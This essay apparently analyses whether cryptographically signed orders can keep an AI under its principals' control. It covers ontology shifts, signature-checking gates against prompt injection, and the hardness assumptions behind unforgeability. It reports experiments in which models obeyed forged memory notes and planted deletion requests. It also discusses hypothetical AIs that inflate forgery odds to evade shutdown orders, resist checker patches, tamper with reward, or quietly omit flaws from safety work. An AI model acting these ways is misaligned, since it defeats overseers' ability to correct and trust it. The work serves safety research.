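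*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses a problem with the same structure. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show, and the designers want to add a "reporter" that answers questions about what is actually happening in the room. They can train it only on scenes that people understand well enough to label. An honest reporter would translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms. Another possible reporter would work out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two give identical answers on the training scenes, so the training data don't favour the honest one. Their answers differ when a thief tampers with the camera so skilfully that no viewer would notice. In the lab's case, the checker's output corresponds to the camera picture and the board's decision to the diamond.

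The data can even favour the wrong meaning. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, imagines people teaching an AI what a strawberry is. One person puts objects in front of a webcam, and another presses a button when the object is a strawberry. If the second person slips and hits the button while a scarf is in front of the webcam, a concept that includes the button can explain that label, but the concept of a strawberry can't. In general, concepts closer to the label in the causal chain fit the data at least as well as earlier ones, and fit better whenever somebody makes a mistake.

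The lab's chain runs from the board's decision through the signing, the arrival and the checker's output to the reward. If the lab labels its data with a checker that has the zero bug, and the data includes a few blank signatures, the labels will always match the checker's output but not always the equation. Arbital adds that an AI can't form a concept of the later links until it understands them. An AI could therefore pass all its early tests with the intended concept and change to another as it becomes more capable.

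The chain also continues past the output. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that they like something about the world, it may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward. No observation can refute this, because the reward arrives in either case.

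Recent evidence suggests that language models do merge properties that coincide in training. Developers mark each stretch of a model's text with its source, such as the user, an outside tool or the model's own reasoning. In ordinary conversations, each source's marker coincides with its style of writing. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the same passages inside each marker in turn and trained simple classifiers to detect the effect of the markers alone on a model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. With the correct markers, passages in the style of the model's reasoning received an average score of 85% for being its own reasoning. The score was 83% without any markers and 85% when the markers attributed everything to the user. The model seems to have had one internal feature for both properties,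 and that feature tracked the style when the style and the marker conflicted.

The style of an order doesn't affect whether its signature is valid, but a model that has only seen genuine signed orders might learn to look for a long block of digits under the text, which anyone can fake. So the lab also needs to show it signatures that fail the check. The lab can stage most of the cases in the table by replaying old orders, installing a broken checker, and factoring a modulus as small as 3233 to make real forgeries. Correct labels for all these cases give the AI evidence about which of the five meanings to use.

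Labels like these can rule out the equation and the output as the whole goal. Intent is harder to specify with labels, because somebody at the lab has to know what the board meant. If a blackmailer fools the staff too, they will label the order genuine, and the concept that best fits the labels will be "an order that the staff believe the board meant". This is the same problem as with the second reporter, which works out what a person would conclude.

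The lab could also try to test which concept the AI has learned. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model that predicts well has also learned the law behind its predictions, such as the Newtonian mechanics behind planetary orbits. The method repeatedly fits the model to small artificial datasets that obey the law, then examines the function it extrapolates from each. For signatures, the lab could use datasets in which the label depends on validity and see whether the model labels new cases according to the equation or the program's output. That might catch a bad concept early, but it wouldn't rule out the concept changing later.

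### Which meanings survive a new world model

Even if an AI starts with the right concept of "validly signed", it could lose that concept when its world model changes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result in *Natural Latents* that helps to sort the five meanings. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when the first agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the second agent's, whatever the second agent's latent is.

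They find two conditions for the guarantee. The first, mediation, is that the latent accounts for everything the observations have in common, so the observations are independent once the latent is known. The second, redundancy, is that each observation alone is enough to work out the latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because any large chunk of the gas reveals it and the details of separate chunks are otherwise unrelated. If both agents' latents satisfy mediation, the first agent has its guarantee exactly when its own latent also satisfies redundancy.

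Suppose two machines each keep a log of the AI's input, with the public key, the message and the signature. Either log is enough to compute whether the verification equation holds, so that result satisfies redundancy. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the logs share a whole message and the result is a single bit, but translation in one direction doesn't require mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that accounts for everything the logs share must determine whatever can be computed from each log alone. So any later world model that accounts for everything the logs share will determine whether the equation holds.

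The board's intent fails this test because a willing order and a coerced one leave identical logs. Other records, such as the minutes of the meeting and a director's private diary, might each reveal what the board wanted. If they do, the concept of the board's intent will survive roughly to the extent that they agree.

The theorem requires both models to make the same predictions about the logs, and it guarantees only that the answer is somewhere in the new model, not that the AI's goal will keep using it. Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why ensuring that is difficult. People's goals depend on latent variables in their own world models, and they care about the true values of those variables, which may differ from anybody's estimates. But a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. Somebody can want ghosts to be happy, and it's unclear what an AI should do about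 that if there are no ghosts. Similarly, "what the board meant" might not correspond to anything real if three directors misread the motion and two others voted for it as a bargaining move.

### Copies, simulations and broken checkers

Precise definitions can fail too. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* imagines an agent that wants to make diamonds, defined as carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms. The agent then learns that atoms have nuclei and that some carbon atoms, called carbon-14, have two extra neutrons. The original definition doesn't settle whether carbon-14 counts toward the agent's goal.

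The lab's AI faces a similar choice about what "its" means in "its real input" when it learns that it runs in a thousand copies. If "its" refers to one running process, a stop order that reaches one copy stops only that copy. If it refers to every process with the same weights, the copies have to pass orders on. Signatures help with this because each copy can check a forwarded order itself. But the thousand copies might then each carry out an order to pay a supplier $10,000, for a total of $10 million. The single-use number prevents this only if the copies share a record of the numbers they have used, which the lab has to anticipate.

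If the AI learns that its inputs may be simulated, examining them more closely may not settle whether they are. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes tampering that no possible sensor would reveal, in which tiny machines replace the objects in a room with fakes and reproduce the sound of an egg breaking. A signature offers some protection, because the AI can ask the board to sign a fresh random number, and whoever runs the simulation can't produce a valid signature without using the secret key or getting the board to use it. However, they might be able to replace the public key in the AI's memory with their own, and then they can sign whatever they like.

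How the AI responds to the possibility that its input is simulated depends on its goal. If its goal is about real arrivals, it should obey even if it thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that its input is real, because nothing it does in a simulation counts. Arbital's diamond agent reasons similarly when it believes only in classical atoms. It keeps acting for the sake of unlikely universes in which carbon atoms are fundamental, which is useless to anyone who wanted diamonds in this one. The lab, however, gets the result it wants, provided the AI has no other goal that obedience would set back. If the AI's goal is about outputs, simulated orders count as much as real ones, so the easiest way for it to follow many orders is to run simulations full of easy ones.

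The AI will also learn that its checker is a physical device that makes mistakes. Repeating the check guards against random faults but not against a bug, which produces the same mistake each time. If the lab finds the zero bug and wants to patch it, an AI with a goal about the equation should welcome the patch, but an AI with a goal about the checker's outputs has a reason to resist, because it might lose easy approvals.

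### When forgery becomes feasible

The last discovery to consider is that somebody can forge signatures. Take an order that the board hardly ever gives, such as shutting down every copy of the AI. Suppose that on any given day the probability of a genuine one is 1 in 10,000, which works out at about one in 27 years. Let f be the probability that, on a day without a genuine order, a false one arrives and passes the check. If genuine orders always pass, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an order that has passed is genuine:

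P(genuine | passes) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × f)

When f is 2^-128, or about 3 × 10^-39, the probability that the order is false is about 3 × 10^-35, which is small enough for the AI to ignore.

Now let f be 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. The formula gives a probability of 0.0001/0.0010999, or about 9%, that a shutdown order that passes is genuine. Over 10,000 days the AI should expect one genuine shutdown order and about ten forged ones. The same signature would still be good evidence for a routine order. If the board gives a certain order every other day, and f is again 1 in 1,000, an order of that kind that passes is 99.9% likely to be genuine. So forgery undermines rare orders first, including the emergency orders for which the lab most needs the key.

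The value of f has to include every way a false order could get through. If a bug or a hardware fault lets one through on one day in a billion, the 2^-128 hardly matters, and the probability that a shutdown order is false rises to about 1 in 100,000. That is still very low, but it now depends more on the checker than on the mathematics.

With f at 1 in 1,000, the choice between the five meanings has large consequences. An AI with a goal about arrivals obeys every order that passes, even though ten out of eleven shutdown orders come from forgers. An AI with a goal about signings treats the signature as evidence and may ignore the one genuine order. It might reasonably obey anyway if ignoring a genuine shutdown order would do more than ten times as much harm as obeying a forged one. But weighing those harms takes the kind of judgement that the key was supposed to make unnecessary.

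The AI also estimates f itself. An AI that would rather keep running has a motive to overestimate f, and a slight exaggeration is enough, because once it puts f above 1 in 10,000 it can conclude that a shutdown order is more likely false than genuine. The lab may be better off with an AI that obeys even forged shutdown orders, since a needless shutdown is usually easy to undo. The reverse is true of an order to publish the model's weights, because publication is hard to undo.

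### What the signed words ask for

Suppose the AI is certain that the board signed and meant an order to "shut down every copy". The directors were thinking of programs running on the lab's servers when they wrote it. The AI's world model may also contain paused programs, backup files, a version that another company has retrained, and a smaller model trained to imitate the original. The signature authenticates the order's wording but doesn't determine which of these count as copies.

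Deciding such cases is partly a value judgment. Arbital compares the carbon-14 question to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much chimpanzees matter. Similarly, whether the smaller model is a copy depends on why the board wanted a shutdown. The backup files can stay if the board wanted to save electricity, but probably not if it had found that the AI was dangerous.

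The board could be more exact by signing a list of hashes, one for each file to delete. The list identifies those files exactly, but it doesn't cover a file that differs by a single bit, because that file has a different hash. Or the board could sign a statement of purpose, such as "make sure that nothing with your goals keeps running". That covers far more of what the board cares about, but it relies on the concept of a goal, which is much harder to define than a file.

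The AI can also ask, but Arbital warns that this may reproduce the original problem, because an AI with an outdated idea of its programmers may not know whom to ask. The key helps here because the AI can recognise the board's reply by the same check as before.

The question still has to be in words that the directors understand. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which an AI's thinking doesn't correspond neatly to human concepts at any level. Such an AI might use words only to predict what a person would say, without expressing what it knows. A signed "yes" to its question shows that the directors approved a description, which may leave out the thing they would have objected to. *The Pointers Problem* gives an example in which an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. They rank worlds low when they see mass graves in the news,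 and the AI learns to prefer killings that stay out of the news.

### How far simplicity helps

A defender of the key could reply that "signature check" is a far simpler concept than "human" or "good", so an AI is more likely to learn it exactly. The toy RSA check can be defined in one sentence. Real schemes also need hashing, padding and rules about zeros, but a programmer can write all of these down, which nobody can do for "good".

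This reply is right about the equation. An AI that can read a cryptography textbook will almost certainly have that concept, and it has little reason to lose it. But the other four meanings require more. The arrival requires a concept of which inputs are real and which are the AI's own, the signing requires a concept of having a secret, and the intent requires an understanding of most of human psychology.

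A preference for simple concepts could even work against the lab. Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complexity when training the reporter, in the hope that this favours the honest one. An honest reporter needs only a translation of each human concept into the AI's terms, whereas the other needs an entire model of how a person thinks. But the translation grows with the AI's world model, while the model of a person stays the same size. Reporting how many people are in a room, for example, may require translating fields into atoms, atoms into molecules and molecules into bodies. With enough layers, the honest reporter becomes the more complex of the two, and the penalty selects the other one.

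In the lab's case, the competing concept is "the program output 1", which refers to one bit in a known place in the machine and is much simpler than a model of a person. An AI under pressure to keep its concepts simple may prefer this concept to "a passing pair arrived at my real input" even before its world model grows.

A rule that is simple to write down can also be hard for a neural network to learn from examples. Networks learn by many small adjustments, each of which has to improve the results a little. A signature check gives almost no credit for being nearly right, because changing one digit of a valid signature nearly always makes it fail, and valid and invalid signatures look alike on the surface. With keys of six hundred digits, a network is more likely to learn to call a checking program and trust its answer, so "validly signed" would again refer to the program's output. The simplicity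 of the check is most useful to the lab's programmers, who can write it themselves instead of relying on the AI to learn it.

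## Moving the signature check out of the AI and into separate software

An engineer could respond to all this by no longer relying on the AI's concepts. If the lab can't be sure which of five concepts its AI has learned for "validly signed", it can have a separate program check signatures and refuse any action that no signed order covers. A program that sits between an AI and its tools and does this is called a gate. Even if the AI's concept of a valid signature is completely wrong, the gate will still block a payment that has no signed order.

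Researchers built and tested several such gates in 2026, mostly to solve a more immediate problem than ontological crises. A language model reads its instructions, its stored notes and the documents it looks up as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence planted in a document as an order.

### Leaving the judgement to the model

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, measured how well models tell real orders from planted ones without help. Each model managed files and had a tool for deleting them. One note in its memory said to preserve a project folder, and a second, forged note claimed high authority and ordered the folder deleted. With one fixed wording of the forged note, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each called the delete tool in all 150 trials. When the note gave the order without claiming authority, they called it in 0%, 36% and 62%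 of trials, respectively. Anthropic's models never obeyed the forged note.

The rates depend heavily on the wording. Leong tried 50 other forged notes on 29 models. The average rate was 1.2% counting only deletions that named the protected folder, 12.9% including those that named a folder containing it, and 20.2% counting all deletions. GPT-5.5 ignored notes full of official-looking markers, but in 84% of trials it obeyed a calm request to clear temporary files. Stricter instructions seem to help, since 15 models obeyed in only 1.8% of trials when the developer's standing instructions forbade deletion, though Leong had also changed the forged notes.

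Forged authority may not be the main problem. In another test, each of the ten models deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials because a colleague who claimed no rank had casually asked them to in a note. The standing instructions allowed deletion, so this broke no rule, but it suggests that the models tend to act on whatever their memory contains.

The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognised forged notes almost every time and obeyed them anyway. Leong has withdrawn that claim, because the keyword search behind it had counted statements that there was no sign of fabrication as recognition. When Leong repeated the test on ten models and kept full records, the models had voiced doubt before only 25 of the 509 deletions they made in response to forged notes.

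### Signing a form instead of a sentence

A gate needs something definite to compare the AI's actions with. Suppose the board signs a sentence authorising a $10,000 payment to a supplier. A signature covers the exact bits of a message, so "$10,000", "10,000 dollars" and "USD 10000" are three different messages, and a program that reformats the text invalidates the signature. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, require a canonical encoding to prevent this, and because people could otherwise disagree about what the signer authorised.

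Even with a valid signature, the sentence doesn't specify which account should receive the money or whether it also authorizes a second payment tomorrow. The gate would have to interpret English to settle these questions. That requires a language model, so the lab would again be trusting a model's judgement.

The robot design by Chepuri and Srivastava shows what to sign instead. Their example is a hospital robot that delivers medicine, and it works as follows:

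1. The operator asks in ordinary words for a package to go to Nurse Station 101. Software turns the request into a form with fixed fields, such as the robot, the package, the destination, the permitted areas and the expiry time.
2. The operator reads the form, confirms it and signs a hash of its canonical encoding.
3. A language model plans the trip and proposes actions. Another program rewrites each action in the same fields as the form.
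4. The gate checks the signature, the expiry time, the single-use number and the robot's identity. It then compares the action with the form, field by field.
5. A second gate checks that the action is physically safe. The robot moves only if both gates accept.

The operator has to make a vague request specific before signing it. "Bring the package to the office" isn't ready to sign until the form identifies one package and one office. A language model may draft the form, but the draft takes effect only if the operator confirms it. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed a similar method for translating natural-language permissions into access rules that people can audit.

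Suppose the robot's camera picks up a notice that Station 101 has closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model may act on the notice and plan a safe route to Station 103. The gate compares 103 with the signed 101 and blocks the plan. If the notice is true, the operator can sign a new form.

Office work often has many steps, and signing each one would be tedious. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes how staff can authorise a whole job with one signature. They write a template for each step that names the tool, fixes some of its inputs and limits what the AI may fill in for the rest. Each template contains the hash of the next one, and the staff sign the hash of the first template together with the number of steps. If somebody alters step five, its hash no longer matches the one stored in step four. Updating the stored hash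 changes step four's own hash, and so on back to the first step, whose hash then no longer matches the signed one. The gate releases one template at a time, and the AI's next tool call has to satisfy it.

In their notation, the gate allows an action a at step i only if

Verify(Head) = 1, Verify(Tᵢ) = 1 and Satisfy(Tᵢ, a) = 1.

Here Head is the signed part, Tᵢ is the template for step i, and Satisfy tests whether the action stays within the template's limits. Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker can get any other action through the gate only with negligible probability, even if the attacker has taken over the AI's planning. The proof shows that introducing a new job would require forging the signature, and that altering, adding or removing a step would require finding two inputs with the same hash. Text outside the signed part has no effect because the gate never turns it into a template.

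The theorem assumes unforgeable signatures, a sound hash function and an attacker with limited computing power. The staff must also keep their keys safe, and the hardware that runs the checks must be sound. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents, such as free-form research and coding assistants, because nobody can write out their steps in advance.

### Results with a gate in place

Leong combined two defences. One discards any memory record without a valid cryptographic tag before the model sees it, and the other refuses high-risk tool calls that lack a signed permission. Leong tested four models against three attack channels, with 150 trials for each of the 12 combinations. No unauthorised action went through, while 99.3% to 100% of legitimate actions did. In a separate test of the second defence, three of four models attempted a forbidden deletion in more than 99% of trials, and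 the defence rejected every attempt.

As Leong stresses, these zeros follow from how the software works. A program that rejects every record without a valid tag will do so in the 150th trial just as in the first. The experiment is good evidence that the program does what its designer intended, but little evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who looks for mistakes in it. In testing, Leong found and corrected one mistake in how the gate judged a record's age.

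Leong's tags also differ from true signatures because one shared secret both makes and checks them, so a gate that can check a tag could also create one. The lab would do better with a true signature, since the gate would store only the public key.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested their gate in 240 trials on two language models, using text from an untrusted source to try to change the robot's mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed the change in 11 of 60 trials with fixed attacks and 12 of 60 with attacks that adapted to its replies. Qwen2.5 7B did so in 50 of 60 and 36 of 60. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised proposals. In a smaller test with eleven hand-built attacks, a check for physical safety alone let all eleven through, because delivering to the wrong room isn't dangerous. Using the gate as well blocked all eleven and still allowed all seven ordinary tasks.

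One early failure came from an incomplete mission form, not from the cryptography. The robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written that condition into the signed mission. The gate therefore accepted an unwanted return. It rejected the same action after the researchers added the condition.

Weng and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek-Chat in 69.4% of runs without the gate and in none with it. The gate also stopped all 85 attacks that kept the right tool but changed the payee or the amount, every one of which had worked on GPT-4o-mini. The study also gives the best idea of how much the gate interferes with legitimate work. On 30 simulated office tasks with no attack, the agent fully completed five without the gate and four with it. With planted instructions in the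 files, it completed one without the gate and four with it. Thirty tasks are too few to measure the loss precisely, but strict forms do seem to interfere with some legitimate work.

### The confused deputy

All these gates check where an order came from and whether an action falls within it. An attacker can sometimes pass both checks without forging anything, by getting a program with real authority to use it on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy, a name Leong credits to Hardy. For example, a company's mail system might sign every message it stores to show that the message came through that system. If a stranger emails "delete the old files", the stored copy carries a genuine signature.

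Leong tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a sandbox where permitted deletions really removed files. In some trials the software also held a valid permission to delete files in one folder.

| What the model received | Trials | Trials in which files were deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | 0 (the gate discarded the record first) |
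| Signed record with a planted deletion request, no permission held | 150 | 0 |
| The same, with a permission for one folder and a target outside it | 108 | 0 |
| The same, with the target inside the folder | 42 | 31 |
| Deletion that the owner wanted, inside the folder | 150 | 120 |
| Harmless request to list or archive files | 150 | 0 |

The gate worked correctly in the 31 trials. It had a valid permission for that folder, and nothing in the request distinguished a deletion the owner wanted from one a stranger had planted. Of the wanted deletions, 30 failed, mostly because of a tight limit on the length of the models' replies. With a higher limit, 144 of 150 wanted deletions succeeded, but so did 36 of the 42 planted ones.

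South and colleagues separate authentication, which confirms who somebody is, from authorisation, which determines what that person may do. A signature provides authentication. Authorisation has to come from rules about which signers may order which actions. For example, the mail system's key should not count as permission to delete anything. Such rules handle the easy cases, but they don't help when a signer has the authority but signs something without understanding it, as a busy director might.

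### What a gate achieves with a more capable AI

Checking signatures in separate software largely removes the problem of what the AI means by "validly signed", however much the AI's world model changes. The lab then depends on that software, so a bug like the one that accepted blank signatures becomes more serious.

However, the gate's own categories, such as rooms, packages, folders and accounts, have to match the world. The robot's gate relies on a trusted estimate of the robot's position. If the estimate places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate will approve an action in the wrong room. The gate also relies on the program that rewrites the AI's proposals in the form's fields. As an AI becomes more capable, more of what it could usefully do will fit none of the existing fields. The gate can refuse all of that, which is safe but wastes the new abilities, or people can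 add fields. Adding fields is de Blanc's translation problem again, except that people do the translating and can take their time and check each other's work.

Open-ended work is harder to describe on a form. The board can sign the details of a payment, but it can't list the steps of a research project when nobody knows yet how to do it. It could sign something broad, such as permission to use the lab's computers for a month. But that would also cover most harmful uses of the computers, so the gate would stop very little.

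The gate controls only tool calls, so it cannot block what an AI says in its answers. In the AgentDojo tests, attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded in 8.3% of runs with the gate on. All of these successes came from one attack, which aimed to make the model mention a particular hotel in its answer. If a system mainly advises people, the gate leaves most of its influence unchecked. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández point out that the action a machine carries out may also differ from the request that passed the check. Ruling this out takes additional evidence, such as a record from trusted hardware of what ran.

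A gate also can't make an AI try to follow its principal. In one experiment by Weng and colleagues, Llama 3 8B tried to call the attacker's tool in 76% of cases while the gate was on. The gate blocked every call, but the model was still working for the attacker. This may not matter when the order is to stop, because separate software can check the board's signature and cut the power without the AI's cooperation. It matters a great deal when the order is to find the flaws in a safety plan, because the AI could do the job carelessly or leave out the worst flaw while taking only permitted actions.

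The models that Potham and Harms propose would behave differently, because their overriding objective is to empower the principal to correct them. If such a model noticed that the mission lacked its low-battery condition, it would have a reason to tell the operator. An AI constrained only by a gate has no such reason, and if it has a goal the gate forbids, it has a reason not to report the mistake. This problem grows with capability, because a more capable AI is likely to notice more mistakes.

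So the engineer's reply supports a narrower conclusion than the original argument, which was that the AI will keep obeying its principal. With a gate, the lab can say only that nobody without the key can authorise the actions the gate controls. The experiments support this fairly well for present systems, and it would be useful whatever the AI wants. But it depends heavily on nobody being able to forge signatures, because a gate will pass any correctly formatted order for which the check returns 1, while a thoughtful AI might hesitate over a validly signed order that made no sense.

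## Unforgeability as a claim about limited computing power

A gate and an AI whose goal is to follow signed orders both depend on the argument's third premise, that nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature on a new instruction. Taken literally, the premise is false, because anyone could guess a valid signature by chance. Cryptographers claim only that an attacker with limited computing power has at most a tiny chance of success.

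### The forgery game

The standard definition comes from Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest, who published it in 1988. Its name is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack, and it describes a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the owner of the key:

1. The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends the challenger a message, and the challenger signs it. The attacker may do this many times, choosing each message after seeing the earlier signatures.
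3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. The attacker wins if the pair passes the check and the challenger never signed that message.

"Existential" means that the attacker wins by forging a signature on any new message, even gibberish. "Chosen-message" refers to the second step. The lab's AI is in roughly this position, since it can send the board questions and see the signed replies, so the step is not as generous to the attacker as it may look.

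The small RSA key from earlier, with modulus 3233 and public exponent 17, shows how much an attacker can gain from that step. Suppose the attacker wants a signature on 66, which the board would refuse to sign. The number 2 is a valid signature on 1752, so the attacker multiplies 66 by 1752 to get 2477 modulo 3233. This looks harmless, so the board signs it and returns 1197. In bare RSA, the signature on a product is the product of the signatures, so 1197 is the wanted signature times 2. Dividing 1197 by 2 modulo 3233 gives 2215, which is a valid signature on 66 because 2215^17 mod 3233 is 66. Hashing the message before signing prevents this forgery, as it prevents the simpler ones.

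The definition must also specify how much computation the attacker may use. Chepuri and Srivastava follow the usual practice of setting this limit in terms of a security parameter κ, which is roughly the length of the key. An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of κ, such as κ³. A probability is negligible if, for every fixed power of κ, it eventually falls below 1 divided by that power as κ grows. For example, 2^-κ is smaller than 1/κ^10 for every κ from 59 upwards. A success rate of 1/κ^10 would not be negligible, because an attacker could make κ^10 attempts, probably succeed, and still count as efficient. A scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins the game with at most negligible probability.

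Some successful attacks don't count as wins. If the attacker persuades the board to sign a harmful order, the order isn't a forgery, because the challenger signed it. A new signature on a message that was already signed doesn't count either. In ECDSA, anyone can turn a valid signature into a second valid one on the same message by subtracting one of its two numbers from a fixed constant. A lab that guarded against replays only by remembering used signatures would accept the altered copy. Including a single-use number in each signed message would let the lab detect the replay.

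### Every message already has a valid signature

A signature scheme has to work on any message its owner might want to sign, so for each message there is a number that the signing algorithm would output and that would pass the check. That number exists whether or not anyone runs the algorithm. Under the small RSA key, 2215 was the valid signature on 66 before the attacker did anything, and every other message from 0 to 3232 has one too. Similarly, there are already numbers that would pass as the board's signatures on "publish the model's weights" and on "never publish the model's weights".

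A valid signature exists for every instruction and its opposite, whether or not anyone has computed it, so the lab can't define binding instructions as those for which one exists. The signature has to arrive with the instruction. Its arrival is evidence that the key holder signed the instruction only because finding a valid signature without the secret key is very hard.

Forging a signature is hard only because of the computation it takes. The public key contains all the information a forger needs, since anyone who factors its modulus can compute the secret exponent. An agent with unlimited computing power could work out every valid signature from the public key alone, so seeing one would give it no information it couldn't have calculated. It might still infer something about the sender if it were certain that every possible sender had limited computing power. But the possible senders may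 include its own copies and other agents like it, which could sign messages without being given the secret key.

The meaning of a valid signature therefore depends on the AI's world model and on the capabilities of the AI and anyone who can reach its input. The pointer can fail without an ontological crisis. Even if the AI kept exactly the concepts of board, key and signature that the lab gave it, a signature would stop being evidence of the board's approval once forgery became easy.

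No real agent has unlimited computing power, and faster hardware alone doesn't bring an agent very close to it. Suppose the best attack on a scheme takes 2^128 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about ten trillion years, and a thousand such machines would need ten billion. If someone finds an attack that takes 2^64 steps, one machine can finish it in 18 seconds. The main worry about a very capable AI is that it will find better attacks.

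Wang and colleagues claim that cryptographic guarantees hold however intelligent the adversary is. This is true if, as they stipulate, the mathematical assumptions are correct, since no amount of insight will find a method that doesn't exist. But the claim is weaker than it looks, because an intelligent adversary may discover that an assumption is false. Outsiders can't distinguish a scheme that has no shortcut from one whose shortcut nobody has published.

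### What has to be true for signatures to exist

Signatures require at least a one-way function. An efficient program can compute such a function, but an efficient attacker who receives its output for a random input has only a negligible chance of finding any input that gives that output.

John Rompel proved in *One-Way Functions Are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures* (1990) that signature schemes exist if and only if one-way functions do. Signatures require one-way functions because key generation turns random choices into a public key. Anyone who could reverse that process would find random choices that produce the same public key, along with a secret key that works with it, and could then sign anything. So if a scheme is unforgeable, its key generation is a one-way function. It was harder to prove that one-way functions are enough to build signatures. Moni Naor and Moti Yung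 had shown in 1989 how to build signatures from a weak kind of hash function, and Rompel showed how to build such a hash function from any one-way function. The construction is far too slow to use, but it shows that signatures need no stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. NP is the class in which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can quickly check a proposed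 group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group.

If P equals NP, an attacker can forge any signature one binary digit at a time. In the earlier example with the message 66, signatures can be written with twelve binary digits. The attacker first asks whether 66 has a valid signature that begins with 1. This is an NP question because such a signature would prove that the answer is yes. The answer is yes, so the attacker then asks whether one begins with 11. The answer is no, so the second digit must be 0. After twelve questions the attacker has 100010100111, which is 2215. A 512-bit signature takes 512 questions. If P equals NP, a computer can answer each of them in polynomial time, so the attacker wins the forgery game against every scheme.

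Signatures therefore require P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough. It concerns the worst case, implying only that every efficient method fails on some inputs, whereas a lab needs attackers to fail on nearly every key its software generates. Factoring, for example, may be hard in the worst case, but finding a factor of a random whole number is often trivial because half of all whole numbers are even. RSA avoids the easy cases by multiplying two large primes, and its users have to assume that those products are almost always hard to factor.

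Satisfiability (SAT), another well-studied problem, gives better evidence of the gap. The task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. According to MIT lecture notes, computers often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, but the same programs still take exponential time on some practical cases. In *Results on a Super Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Vyas and Williams (2020) treated the difficulty of random SAT problems as a separate hypothesis from the difficulty of the worst ones, and found a speed-up for random problems that nobody then had for the worst ones.

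### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Russell Impagliazzo, a complexity theorist at the University of California San Diego, sorted the possibilities into five worlds in his 1995 essay *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*. In the essay, a teacher named Professor Grouse wants to embarrass the young mathematician Gauss by setting a problem Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer. Whether Grouse can do this depends on which world they live in.

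| World | What is true there | Can Grouse succeed? | Do signatures exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful | No, Gauss solves everything Grouse could check | No |
| Heuristica | Hard problems exist, but finding one takes about as long as solving it | No | No |
| Pessiland | Hard problems are easy to produce, but not together with their answers | No, Grouse is stuck too | No |
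| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists as well | Yes | Yes |

The lab's board is in Grouse's position, and the AI is a pupil who may be much cleverer than the teacher. The board's public key is the problem, and its secret key is the answer. In Pessiland the board could easily pose a problem that the AI can't solve, but the board wouldn't know the answer either, so it couldn't sign anything.

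Most cryptographers believe we live in Cryptomania, and everyday software depends on it, but nobody has ruled out any of the five worlds. Signatures would also work in Minicrypt, so they are safer than encryption between strangers, which requires Cryptomania. Which world we live in also depends on what counts as an efficient computer, since a function that is one-way for ordinary computers may not be one-way for quantum computers.

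So the third premise, unlike the first, remains a conjecture about all possible algorithms.

### One key, one size

Even a proof that a scheme is unforgeable in the sense of the game would not guarantee that the lab's own key is safe. The definition concerns what happens as κ grows, but the lab has to choose one κ. At any single size, a fast attack exists, because some short program contains the secret exponent and can forge signatures immediately. For the small RSA key, any signing program that contains the number 2753 can do this. The difficulty for an attacker is finding such a program.

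In practice, people measure a scheme's security by counting the steps needed to attack it. A scheme has "128-bit security" if the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. Because this figure covers only known attacks, it depends on the state of research as well as on the scheme.

Unforgeability is defined by how the work of forging grows with κ, so a scheme can fail the definition and still be secure at a particular κ, or the reverse. Suppose an attack forges in κ^100 steps. The definition counts this as efficient, so the scheme fails, but at κ = 2048 the attack takes 2^1100 steps, which is far too many to carry out. Suppose instead that the best attack takes 2^(κ/40) steps. This is exponential, so the scheme may satisfy the definition, but at κ = 2048 the attack takes about 2^51 steps, which a computer performing ten billion steps a second finishes in three days.

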